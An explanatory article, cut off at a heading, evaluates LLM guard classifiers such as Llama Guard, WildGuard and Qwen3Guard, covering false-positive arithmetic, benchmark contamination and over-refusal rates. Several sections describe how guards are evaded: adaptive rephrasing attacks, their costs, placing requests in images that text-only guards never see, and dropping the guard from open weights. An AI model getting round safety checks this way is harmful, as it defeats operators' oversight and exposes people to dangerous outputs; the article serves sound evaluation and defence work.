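IBM's Granite 4.1 family includes guardian models. IBM's overview of Granite Guardian describes models and small add-on sets of weights that check whether text meets a stated criterion. According to Mozilla.ai's *GraniteGuardian* documentation, operators can write their own criteria and can have the guard reason before it answers, which takes longer. The Mozilla.ai software treats "yes" as a violation, so an operator who wrote "the reply is polite" as a criterion would block polite replies.

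### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful, and its guard has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

- The guard blocks 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests and misses 100.
- It also blocks 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, which is 9,990.
- It blocks 10,890 requests in all, and only 900 of them, or about 8%, are harmful.

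In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, R is the recall and F is the false positive rate, then

share of blocks that are correct = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Raising recall to 99% means the guard blocks 990 harmful requests, but the share of blocks that are correct rises only to 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead leaves 999 mistaken blocks and raises that share to 47%.

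A guard's blocks are correct much more often on collections of labelled examples, because these contain so many harmful items. In Llama Guard's collection, 48% of the requests violated the policy, so a guard with the same 90% recall and 1% false positive rate would be right in about 99% of its blocks. For the same reason, a score of 0.9 from a guard trained on such data doesn't mean that a request from the public has a 90% chance of being harmful.

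How much the 9,990 mistakes matter depends on what the operator does with a flagged request. A user who gets a refusal may rephrase the question. If the service closed accounts after a single flag, it would act on about eleven harmless requests for every harmful one.

A second, more careful check can remove many of the false alarms. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for its slower internal reasoning model, which is too expensive to run on everything. Suppose the second check in our example confirms 95% of the harmful requests that the first one flagged and clears 90% of the harmless ones. The service then blocks 855 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so 46% of its blocks are correct. It also misses 45 more harmful requests, for a total of 145.

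### When two checks miss the same thing

In that arrangement, the service blocks a request only when both checks object. The pipeline rule does the reverse, because either guard can block, so harm gets through only if both miss it. Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of harmful exchanges. The share that both miss is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

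If two checks each miss 10% of harmful exchanges and their errors are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first missed, so 1% get through both, or 10 out of 1,000. If the second check misses half of what the first missed, 50 get through. If both checks fail on exactly the same exchanges, the second adds nothing and 100 get through.

Adding a guard that is very different from the first catches more harm than adding a similar one, but it also blocks more legitimate use. Two checks that each wrongly block 1% of harmless exchanges will together block 1.99% of them if their errors are independent, but only 1% if their errors coincide.

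The errors of existing guards may overlap. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Granite Guardian were all trained partly on material from conversations that Anthropic had published. An input guard and an output guard built from the same base model could also share its gaps, for example in a language it handles poorly. Attackers make shared misses more common by searching for requests that get past every check, as tests of whole pipelines show. To measure how often two guards both miss, an operator has to run them on the same exchanges, because multiplying their separate miss rates may give a figure that is far too low.

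### Who can require the guard

A provider that keeps the target model on its own server can send every request through the guards, and its customers cannot reach the model directly. Anthropic does this with its closed models. Its Constitutional Classifiers are a similar proprietary pipeline, and it used such a pipeline to protect Claude Opus 4 in 2025. McKenzie and colleagues built an open pipeline inspired by Anthropic's so that researchers could study the design. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can require a guard in the same way.

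A person who has downloaded the weights has the model m from the pipeline rule and can compute m(q) directly, so the rule's two conditions never apply. This takes no skill, since he can simply leave out the guard without having to trick it or alter the target model. For this reason, Casper and colleagues exclude filters of this kind from their list of 16 open technical problems for open-weight models.

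Whoever installs a guard decides what it enforces. They can raise the thresholds until the guard blocks nothing, delete a category from Llama Guard's prompt, or give gpt-oss-safeguard a more permissive policy. This freedom also has good uses, since a publisher of crime novels needs different rules from a school. But it means that a developer can't impose its policy on anyone by publishing a guard.

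Developers can avoid part of this problem by using a guard to train the target model, so that the guard's judgements influence the model's weights. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, by rewarding it whenever Qwen3Guard judged both its reasoning and its answer safe. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the share of replies that WildGuard scored as safe rose from 64.7% to 100%, largely because the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%.

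The team then rewarded helpful answers as well and penalized refusals. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%, while WildGuard still rated 98.1% of replies as safe. A second judge, a much larger Qwen model, rated 86.5% of them as safe, up from 47.5% before training.

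## Fixed-prompt tests of guard classifiers

Developers usually test a new guard themselves, on prompts they choose. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guards on the same 1,445 prompts, sorted into 21 categories. Each guard read each prompt once, and a program converted the guard's output into "refuse" or "allow".

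### Ten guards on one list

Young took 1,300 of the prompts from public collections. About 800 were harmful, mostly jailbreaks shared online, and 500 were harmless messages from a collection of ordinary conversations. (His list of sources adds up to 100 more, apparently because it includes harmless JailbreakBench requests that he didn't use.) He created the other 145 for the study, 135 harmful and 10 harmless. Just over half of these presented the request as academic research or company business.

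| Guard | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts allowed | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 82.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 78.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 77.1% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 44.9% | 94.3% | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B (NVIDIA) | 44.8% | 89.8% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
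| Llama Guard 3 1B | 57.6% | 64.1% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 49.9% | 65.7% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 32.2% | 95.9% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| *A program that blocks everything* | 100% | 0% | 61.5% | 93.1% |

The tenth guard, a community version of the original Llama Guard, flagged only 4.5% of the harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy was 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, and Young concludes that it generalizes best.

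Accuracy is a poor measure here because nearly two-thirds of the prompts are harmful. A program that blocked everything would score 64.7% overall, ahead of seven of the ten guards (see the last row, which is not part of Young's study). The same imbalance explains part of Young's finding that small guards beat larger ones from the same family. Llama Guard 3 1B scored 59.9% overall and the 8B version 48.4%, but the 1B version also blocked 36% of the harmless prompts, against 3% for the 8B. If harmful and harmless prompts count equally, the 1B version scores 60.9% and the 8B 59.6%. ShieldGemma's smaller version still leads the larger one by more than five points on that measure.

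### Why accuracy fell on the new prompts

Only 10 of the 145 new prompts were harmless, compared with 500 of the 1,300 public ones. A guard that rarely flags anything will therefore be less accurate on the new set even if its recall stays the same. Llama Guard 3 8B classified 36 of the new prompts correctly. At most 10 of those were harmless, so it flagged between 26 and 36 of the 135 harmful ones, or 19% to 27%. Its recall on the public prompts, calculated the same way, was 21% to 22%. Its recall hardly changed, so its 26-point loss of accuracy comes almost entirely from the smaller share of harmless prompts.

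Qwen3Guard classified 49 of the new prompts correctly, which puts its recall on them between 29% and 36%, a real drop from about 90% on the public prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B flagged roughly half of the harmful prompts in both sets and about a third of the harmless prompts overall. Its small gap between the two sets is therefore weak evidence that it is a good guard, since a guard that flagged prompts at random would have no gap.

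Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the new set. That is easily small enough to show that Qwen3Guard did worse there, but too large to rank it against WildGuard, which scored 7.7 points higher.

He suggests that Qwen3Guard's fall may come from test-set contamination, meaning its training data contained the public test prompts or close copies. He acknowledges he can't prove this. Qwen3Guard's training data is in-house, so outsiders can't search it. The new prompts differ from the public ones in style as well as age. Most public prompts ask for something plainly harmful or use a familiar type of jailbreak, while many of the new ones could come from an employee or a student. The guards together got 96.8% of the business prompts wrong, and the best guard caught only a quarter.

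A researcher could separate the two explanations by adding a set of new requests in the old, plain style and a set of old requests rewritten as business enquiries. If Qwen3Guard caught 90% of the new plain requests and 35% of the rewritten old ones, style would be the cause. The reverse result would make contamination much more likely.

### Labels, formats and missing verdicts

Some of Young's labels are doubtful too. The prompts he appears to count as harmful include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix and a bereaved customer's plea for a late refund. His annotators agreed almost perfectly on labels for the new prompts (0.89 out of 1), but Llama Guard's list of hazards doesn't cover a shop's refund rules. Other prompts only tell the model to drop its restrictions, without asking for anything harmful. A guard for detecting jailbreaks should flag these, but one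 for detecting hazardous content may be right not to. Labels like these probably lower Llama Guard's recall, though they can't explain every miss.

The prompt format can also greatly affect a guard's accuracy. Young retested five of the guards with seven formats, including several written for other guards. Accuracy varied by only 1.0 point for Qwen3Guard and 3.3 points for Llama Guard 3 1B, but ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% and was highest with a format written for a different guard. Young left out Llama Guard 3 8B, so the test doesn't show how much of its low score is due to the format. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes a safer procedure. The company ran each guard as its developer documents, published the prompts it used, and wrote a policy for the guards that require one. It did this in partnership with NVIDIA,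 whose guards were among those it tested.

Other evidence does suggest that Llama Guard 3 8B misses many harmful requests. *SingGuard* (2026), which introduces a rival guard, reports that Llama Guard caught 58% of the harmful requests in one multilingual test set and 29% in another. In both sets, about 95% of the requests it flagged were harmful. Young's results show the same pattern of few false alarms and many missed harmful requests.

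Two of the guards Young tested sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6% of its replies and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. When a prompt asked for an example of fake news for a journalism class, the Granite guard wrote the article. Young considers this worse than an ordinary miss because the guard itself produces the harmful text. It would be worse if the software showed the guard's output to the user, but a pipeline normally needs only the verdict and can discard the rest.

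A missing verdict is probably the more common problem, and it forces the software to block or allow the request by default. Young reports in his text that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B allowed 12.5% of harmful prompts, but one of his charts shows it missing 51%. The most likely explanation is that the larger figure includes replies from which his program could not read a verdict. If so, a pipeline that blocked these requests by default would have stopped far more harmful prompts than one that allowed them, but also more harmless ones.

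### Requests, reasoning and answers

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning can contain harmful instructions even when the final answer is a refusal, which matters if users can read it. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on requests, reasoning and final answers separately.

The test used 1,993 requests in English and Chinese, 57% of them unsafe. The unsafe requests came from S-Eval, a test set with nine risk categories and ten attack strategies, and the safe ones from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Reasoning and answers came from two open-weight models and from copies of both altered so that they no longer refuse, which gave 5,000 complete examples. Three other language models labelled each part by majority vote. Human annotators stepped in only when none of the models in the majority could quote a passage to support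 its label.

Wu and colleagues score the guards mainly by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A guard that correctly flags 60 of 100 harmful items and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones has a recall of 60%, a precision of 75% and an F1 of 67%. The table gives F1 for some of the guards and, for comparison, for a program that flags everything.

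| Guard | Requests | Reasoning | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | 91.2% | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.4% | 75.7% | 83.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B (Alibaba) | 88.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 87.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 59.6% | 69.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1% | 63.1% | 66.0% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 57.9% |
| Llama Guard 1 | 39.9% | 24.3% | 34.7% |
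| *A program that flags everything* | 72.6% | 63.0% | 62.1% |

The 18 guards had an average F1 of 75.8% on requests, 66.3% on reasoning and 70.5% on answers. WildGuard's score fell the most, from 86.4% on requests to 59.6% on reasoning, so a guard that scores well on requests may not score well on the other stages.

PolyGuard-8B did best on requests, with a false negative rate (the share of unsafe requests it passed) of 9.6% and a false positive rate (the share of safe requests it flagged) of 9.1%. YuFeng-XGuard-8B did best at the other two stages, with false negative and false positive rates of 13.7% and 15.8% on reasoning, and 10.6% and 14.8% on answers. At that last rate, a service would block about one in seven harmless answers, which would annoy many customers.

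Llama Guard 3 8B has almost the same F1 on requests as a program that flags everything, but its errors are mostly missed harmful requests rather than false alarms. Wu and colleagues found that its precision is higher than its recall. Its F1 is 73.1%, so its recall must lie between 58% (if every flag is correct) and 73%. Young reported a recall of 21.8% for the same guard. His jailbreak prompts, labels and format could all have contributed to the difference.

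ShieldGemma's results conflict even more sharply. In Young's test, the 9B version blocked only 4% of the harmless prompts and missed most of the harmful ones, whereas Wu and colleagues found that it blocked far too much. Different policies and thresholds could well explain both results. The two studies' findings on size also conflict. In *TRACE*, larger guards generally did better than smaller ones from the same family.

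Some weaknesses also don't show up in the averages. When the requests were written in a simple code or cipher, PolyGuard-8B's F1 on reasoning fell to 15.3%, and WildGuard correctly flagged none of them.

The guards built on Qwen models did particularly well. Wu and colleagues think the strength of the underlying model is one reason, but one of the three models that labelled the data was also a Qwen model. Related models may make similar mistakes, and a guard that makes the same mistakes as a labeller is marked correct for them.

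### When the test data is familiar

A guard can also benefit from training on the source of the test prompts. Octopus, one of the guards in *TRACE*, was trained on S-Eval, and S-Eval shares several authors with YuFeng-XGuard. Octopus still scored lower on requests than Qwen3Guard-8B (82.6% against 88.4%), though it might have scored even lower on an unfamiliar set.

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report a much more extreme case in *GuardNet*. The detector protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.0 on 50 prompts that overlapped with public data, but 0.0 on 200 JailbreakBench prompts that Neves and colleagues describe as unseen by all the classifiers they tested. They treat this as evidence that the detector had memorized public examples.

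The detector, protectai-v2, may have memorized some prompts, but the comparison can't show that it did. Its developers built it to detect prompt injection, while the JailbreakBench prompts are plain requests, half of them harmful, with no hidden instructions to detect. The reported F1 of zero is also suspect. Neves and colleagues present it as the best F1 at any threshold, but a threshold low enough to flag all 200 prompts would give 0.67. They also report that the detector scored harmful prompts above harmless ones somewhat more often than chance. The zero was therefore probably measured at a single threshold.

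They work for a company that was testing its own product, GuardNet, against the detector. GuardNet's F1 also fell, from 0.92 to 0.71, and it flagged 53% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts. Whether a test set is "unseen" depends on the training data of the guard being tested. Young used JailbreakBench as one of his public sets, and the guards made fewer mistakes on it than on his other harmful prompts.

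A guard can score higher on prompts that resemble its training data, even if it was not trained on those exact prompts. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled 18 collections containing about 105,000 prompts and trained simple classifiers on the activations of four language models. He measured how well they separated harmful from harmless prompts using the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

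A classifier using Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 under the usual method, in which the training and test prompts come from the same collections. When Fomin left one collection at a time out of training and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across the four models, the usual method overstated the AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

The classifiers had partly learned to recognize where prompts came from. Six of the collections contained only harmful prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier that recognized the layout of office emails, for example, could mark them all as harmless regardless of their content. A separate classifier identified which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Collections that mixed harmful and harmless prompts also had a gap, so one-sided collections don't fully explain it.

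Fomin tested his own classifiers, so his results don't show how much published guards depend on such cues. Still, they offer a plausible explanation for Qwen3Guard's fall that doesn't require any test prompts to have leaked into its training data. They also raise a problem for the two large comparisons, one by Young and the other by Wu and colleagues, because the public harmful prompts in both came mostly or entirely from different collections than the harmless ones.

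### Several policies at once

The scoring rule can make a guard look worse than it is. OpenAI reported scores of 46.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and 43.6% for the 20b version, but a text counted as a failure even if the guard judged it correctly under four of five policies.

If the guard judges each of *k* policies correctly with probability *a*, and its mistakes are independent, its expected score is *aᵏ*. A score of about 46% could therefore come from 85.7% accuracy on each of five policies or 92.6% on each of ten. OpenAI's report does not include the number of policies used, so readers can't calculate the accuracy on each policy.

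The figures are still useful for comparing models on the same task. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 43.2%, OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner 52.2%, and the two gpt-oss models from which OpenAI made the guards about 32%. The guards' extra training therefore helped considerably with applying policies. The guards did much better on public datasets with a simpler scoring rule. Both had an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and about 79% to 80% on ToxicChat, a set of user messages to a chatbot. The smaller guard was slightly ahead on ToxicChat, which suggests that the larger one isn't always worth its extra cost.

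### Other languages

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on exam questions in 14 languages, but this measured its knowledge as a chat model, not its ability to classify text. Tests of classification in 2026 had mixed results. In *TRACE*, 17 of the 18 guards had a higher F1 on Chinese requests than on English ones. The exception was Llama Guard 4, which scored 57.4% on Chinese and 69.1% on English.

Guard classifiers can perform much worse in languages other than English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports its developers' own results for a guard in two sizes. The smaller version missed fewer harmful prompts in every other language group than in English, but it wrongly flagged 68.5% of the safe prompts in the Indic group and 62.7% in the Southeast Asian group. Recall alone would therefore make the guard look better in those two groups than in English.

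Averages over several guards can hide such changes. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), a study of guards for AI agents, average recall across five small general-purpose guards fell by only 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points in other languages. Yet one of NVIDIA's guards changed its verdict on 10.8% of items in Swahili and 11.1% in Amharic. Some verdict changes cancel out, and some would occur even if the language stayed the same. For a different guard, subtracting the effect of a placebo cut the rate of verdict changes in Turkish from 9.3% to 4.8%. Two of the larger models in the study showed no shift in any group of languages.

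Translating an English test set into another language also keeps the policy behind the original. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by starting from 17 regulatory documents in 13 jurisdictions and using prompts written directly in each language. Each rule was turned into pairs of prompts, one that breaks the rule and one that mentions the same dangerous subject for a permitted purpose. A guard has to distinguish a request for instructions from, for example, a question about how to report the offence.

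Five language models labelled the prompts, and Zhao and colleagues kept only those on which at least four agreed. Human annotators agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time on average. A guard that judged exactly like those annotators would therefore score about 82% accuracy, and one that scored 90% would be closer to the five models than to the people. Discarding the disputed prompts probably removed many of the hardest cases.

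### False alarms on harmless prompts

General collections of harmless prompts are often too easy to reveal over-refusal, because few guards would block a question about meal planning. Harder tests use harmless prompts that contain alarming words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts with one, two or three words typical of prompt injection. The false positive rate of IBM's Granite guard rose from 1.77% with one such word to 10.62% with three, while Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.54%. Llama Guard 3's reached only 0.88%. The three guards' highest rates correspond to twelve, four and one of about 113 prompts, so only the rise for the Granite guard is very clear.

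Llama Guard's low rate also has to be read alongside its low recall, because a guard that flags almost nothing will pass any test made up only of harmless prompts. Artificial Analysis therefore plots recall against the share of safe prompts allowed, separately for each of its three test sets. One set, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts with alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts. In another, ToxicChat, only about 7% of the messages are toxic, which is closer to what a public service might receive.

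A guard's false positive rate depends on which harmless prompts it is tested on. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports false positive rates for its own guard of 4.00% on harmless prompts that sound harmful and 9.05% on WildJailbreak, another test set. An operator who wants to know how many customers a guard will block would learn more from testing it on a sample of the service's own harmless traffic than from either number.

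### What a fixed list can rank

Fixed tests can identify large differences between guards when the policy, format and type of text stay the same. Qwen3Guard-8B and WildGuard clearly beat the Llama Guard models at judging requests in both Young's study and *TRACE*, even though the two used different prompts and labels. These results are good evidence for choosing an input guard for similar English requests, but they are not enough for choosing a guard for reasoning, where WildGuard did badly, or for deciding between guards a few points apart.

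An operator also learns more about attacks from a poor result than from a good one. If a guard lets through 20% of the prompts on a published list, an attacker can use those prompts. If it catches them all, the attacker has to find a prompt that isn't on the list, and the test doesn't measure how hard that is.

If a guard has a recall of 90% and its mistakes are independent, an attacker who tries ten differently worded versions of the same harmful request has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one through. With twenty versions, the chance rises to 88%. In practice the mistakes won't be independent. A clumsy attacker might try ten versions that all fail for the same reason, while a skilled one could do much better than these figures by using each failure to choose the next version. A prompt that gets past a guard once will usually do so again, because operators normally run guards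 with little or no randomness.

Adding prompts from earlier attacks makes a fixed-prompt test harder but not adaptive. *BabelSafe* includes prompts that software optimized to get past guards, but every guard receives the same finished prompts. Fomin cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences.

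## Tests of a guard and a target model together

Suppose a guard misses 30 of 100 harmful requests and the target model refuses 25 of those, so the attacker gets five harmful answers. If the operator switches to a target model that refuses only five of the 30, the attacker gets 25, although the guard performs as well as before. Only a test of the whole pipeline would reveal the change.

An operator can't tell from the overall attack success rate what to fix. A rate of 5% could come from a strong guard in front of a compliant model, or from a useless guard in front of a model that refuses nearly everything. In the second case, the operator is paying for a guard that does nothing, and might find this out only after changing the model. Testers therefore need to run the whole pipeline and record what each part did.

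### Six guards around one model

McKenzie and colleagues tested six guards with the open-weight model Qwen3-14B. Each guard checked both the requests and the model's answers. Four were published guards: WildGuard, Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma. The other two were general chat models, Gemma 2 and Qwen3, which the researchers prompted to judge whether a text requested or provided information that could help someone cause harm. The prompt included instructions and two worked examples, and the researchers calculated the scores in the same way as ShieldGemma's.

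McKenzie and colleagues used 4,000 harmless requests to match the pipelines at a 15% refusal rate, and split the blocking as evenly as they could between the two checks. If the two checks' mistakes were independent, each could block about 7.8% of harmless traffic (1 − 0.922² = 0.15). They report that this put the Gemma guard's threshold at 0.047 for requests and 0.011 for answers, so the guard blocked a lot of text that it scored as probably harmless.

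The harmful requests came from two datasets, StrongREJECT and ClearHarm. StrongREJECT has 313 requests on subjects such as illegal goods, violence and disinformation. Many of these requests resemble questions that people ask for legitimate reasons. ClearHarm contains requests about weapons, which a model could fulfil only by giving seriously dangerous information. GPT-4o judged the answers, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer contained no refusal and got full marks for being convincing and specific.

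The researchers used three published black-box attacks. The first rephrases a request persuasively, and they allowed it up to 40 tries per request. The second rewrites the request as part of another task, with up to 200 tries, and the third alters its spelling at random, with up to 1,000. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any try succeeded. The table gives the attack success rates for the first two attacks.

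| Guard | StrongREJECT, rephrasing | ClearHarm, rephrasing | ClearHarm, rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 84% | 28% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47% | 77% | 42% |
| WildGuard | 41% | 64% | 100% |
| Qwen3 with examples | 33% | 1% | 9% |
| ShieldGemma | 24% | 13% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 with examples | 12% | 0% | 0% |

The third attack never succeeded against more than 4% of requests when a guard was present, though it reached 62% on ClearHarm without one.

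Gemma 2 with worked examples in its prompt did best, beating even ShieldGemma, which Google made by training the same base model further as a guard. This doesn't show that training a guard is useless, because the question in the Gemma prompt fits ClearHarm closely, whereas ShieldGemma's training also had to cover topics such as hate speech. One of the worked examples was also a dangerous question presented as an academic exercise, much like some of the attack's rephrasings. Gemma 2's advantage might be smaller under a different policy or against a different attack.

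The ranking of the other guards depended on the attack. WildGuard did better than Llama Guard 4 against rephrasing, but it stopped nothing when the attack rewrote the ClearHarm requests. The set-up may also have worsened Llama Guard 3's results. The model normally classifies an answer together with the request, but the researchers left the request blank when it checked answers.

McKenzie and colleagues were concerned that most of the pipelines did worse on ClearHarm, the more dangerous set. For the rephrasing attack, the "None" row shows that nearly all of this difference came from the target model. Without a guard, the model complied with 65% of the StrongREJECT requests and 99% of the ClearHarm ones. WildGuard lowered these rates to 41% and 64%, which is a reduction of about a third on each set. The two Llama Guards also reduced success by similar proportions on both sets.

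### One attempt and forty attempts

The arithmetic of repeated attempts is the same for a pipeline as for a guard alone. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then

P(at least one success in *n* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that all 40 fail is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. The attacker therefore has about a 55% chance of at least one success. The attack success rate for this pipeline would be 2% in a study that allowed one attempt per request and about 55% in one that allowed 40.

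An average of 2% could also mean that two requests in 100 always get through and the other 98 never do. In that case, 40 attempts at each request would still succeed on only 2% of requests. Most pipelines probably fall between these cases, so testers should measure the success rate for both single and repeated attempts.

Results after many attempts can also make a guard look less useful than it is. Suppose every ClearHarm request had the same chance of success on each rephrasing. The 99% success rate after 40 tries without a guard would then mean about 11% per try, and the 13% rate with ShieldGemma would mean about 0.35% per try. The guard would have made each try about thirty times less likely to succeed, although the reported rate fell less than eightfold. This difference matters most to a provider that can close an account after a few suspicious requests.

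### When the attacker responds to the guard

McKenzie's first tests were not adaptive, even though the attacker made 40 attempts, because the guard's decisions on earlier attempts did not affect how the attacker rephrased later ones.

McKenzie and colleagues adapted one attack to the Gemma 2 pipeline, seeing only its outputs and which component had blocked each attempt, and it succeeded on 71% of ClearHarm requests. Another attack, which they developed on a different pipeline, succeeded on 33% when used against the Gemma 2 pipeline. The first attack took 507 hours of computing on an H100, a data-centre chip, and the second took 15. The researchers estimate that the attacks cost about $1,000 and $30, not counting the work of finding suitable settings. The 33% slightly overstates how well an attacker with no access to the pipeline would do, because the researchers saved time by checking candidate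 attacks on the pipeline's separate guards.

The 0% and 71% success rates come from tests with the same guards, thresholds and harmful requests, and the attacker had 40 rephrasings of each request in both. The 0% result, from fixed prompts, shows that the pipeline stops someone who copies known attacks, which is useful to an operator whose users mostly do that. It shows very little about someone with a thousand dollars and a reason to persist. The guards had some effect even in the test with the 71% rate, since the same requests succeeded 99% of the time without them.

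Nasr and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that fixed or low-budget attacks often make a defence look stronger than it is, and that a convincing test must include strong attackers who adapt to the defence.

McKenzie and colleagues advise operators to make a guard's block look the same as the target model's own refusal, so that an attacker can't tell which component to attack. They also advise against publishing guards or closely related models. An operator who uses an open guard can't fully follow this second recommendation, but training the guard further on private data would make it less like the copy an attacker can download.

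### Counting blocks and refusals separately

The tester, unlike the attacker, should know which component refused. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, point out that this costs nothing to record. A request that an input guard blocks never reaches the target model, so a block and a target-model refusal can't both happen for the same request. The tester counts blocks by looking for the fixed message that the software returns, and has a judge count refusals among the remaining replies. From these two numbers,

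guard's share = blocks / (blocks + target-model refusals)

With 28 blocks and 34 target-model refusals, for example, the guard's share is 28/62, or 45%.

The main test put WildGuard in front of two open-weight models that accept text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each combination received 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, with one attempt at each. The second and third rows of this table differ only in the guard's input.

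| What WildGuard read | Blocks | Target-model refusals | Guard's share | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed harmless sentence, while the request was in an image | 0 | 36–91 | 0% | 7–59% |
| A disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% | 25–48% |
| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% | 1% |

A results table that listed only the guard, the models and the harmful requests would describe all three rows identically. The first row used plain requests instead of disguised ones, so it differs from the others in more than what the guard reads, which Zhang and colleagues give as the only difference between the settings. It is better compared with the same plain requests sent as text, all 100 of which WildGuard blocked.

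When the researchers repeated the disguised tests from the beginning, the guard again blocked 28 to 30 times when it read what the attacker sent and 98 times when it read the original. Because they had devised the analysis after collecting their first data, they also registered its predictions and then tested them on 20 new combinations, where the predictions held.

The count of blocks is more reliable than the count of target-model refusals, which depends on a judge. The paper reports 75 refusals by InternVL3 when it received requests as images without a guard, but 91 when WildGuard was present and blocked nothing. The model should have received the same input both times, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

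Zhang and colleagues caution that the share divides up a pipeline's refusals and doesn't measure how much harm the guard prevents. In one combination with InternVL3, WildGuard blocked 28 disguised requests, but the attack success rate fell only from 57% to 48%. In the repeat, it fell from 61% to 45%. If the model treated the other 72 requests as it would have without a guard, the 28 blocks prevented nine harmful answers the first time and 16 the second, and the rest of the blocked requests would have failed anyway.

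The share and the benefit can differ even more than this. Suppose a target model would refuse 95 of 100 harmful requests, and the guard blocks exactly the five that the model would have answered. The guard's share is only 5%, but it prevents all the harm. If the model would instead refuse all 100 and the guard blocks 50 of them first, the guard's share is 50%, but it prevents no harm.

### Guards that never receive the image

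WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 8B accept only text. When Zhang and colleagues put each request in an image, the software passed these guards only the accompanying text, which was the same harmless sentence every time, so they could not tell one request from another. GuardReasoner-VL, which also reads images, received the request whether it was in text or in an image.

The next table gives results per 100 requests, with Pixtral as the target model except in the last two columns. Those columns cover harmless requests, both ordinary ones and ones chosen because models tend to refuse them. Zhang and colleagues took those figures with InternVL3 as the target, but an input guard classifies a request before the target model is involved.

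| Guard | Form of request | Blocked | Refused by target | Harmful answers | Harmful answers without the guard | Ordinary harmless blocked | Difficult harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 13 | 78 |
| WildGuard | Image | 0 | 36 | 59 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 81 | 10 | 9 | 45 | 1 | 10 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Image | 0 | 34 | 61 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
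| GuardReasoner-VL | Text | 99 | 0 | 1 | 45 | 14 | 76 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Image | 98 | 0 | 2 | 60 | 11 | 81 |

Each text-only guard allowed all 300 inputs, from plainly harmful to plainly innocent, which shows that the guards were not judging the images at all. A test with only harmful images would have made their zeros look like very poor recall. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because a guard would switch from allowing every image to blocking every image once the threshold fell below the score of that one sentence.

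The effect of the gap depends on the target model. WildGuard cut Pixtral's harmful answers to text requests by 45 in 100 but made practically no difference for image requests. The same gap barely showed with InternVL3, which gave harmful answers to only 8% of the image requests even without a guard. A tester who counted all of the refusals together would have found 100 with GuardReasoner-VL and 91 with WildGuard, but GuardReasoner-VL made 99 of the 100, while InternVL3 itself made all 91 of the refusals in the WildGuard test.

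An operator can close the gap with a guard that reads images. Extracting the text from an image before the guard checks it might also work, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. They tested only guards that check requests. An output guard like those in McKenzie's pipelines would still receive a harmful answer if the model wrote it as text, so even a text-only guard might catch the answer after missing the request.

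### Why the 99% case cannot occur in deployment

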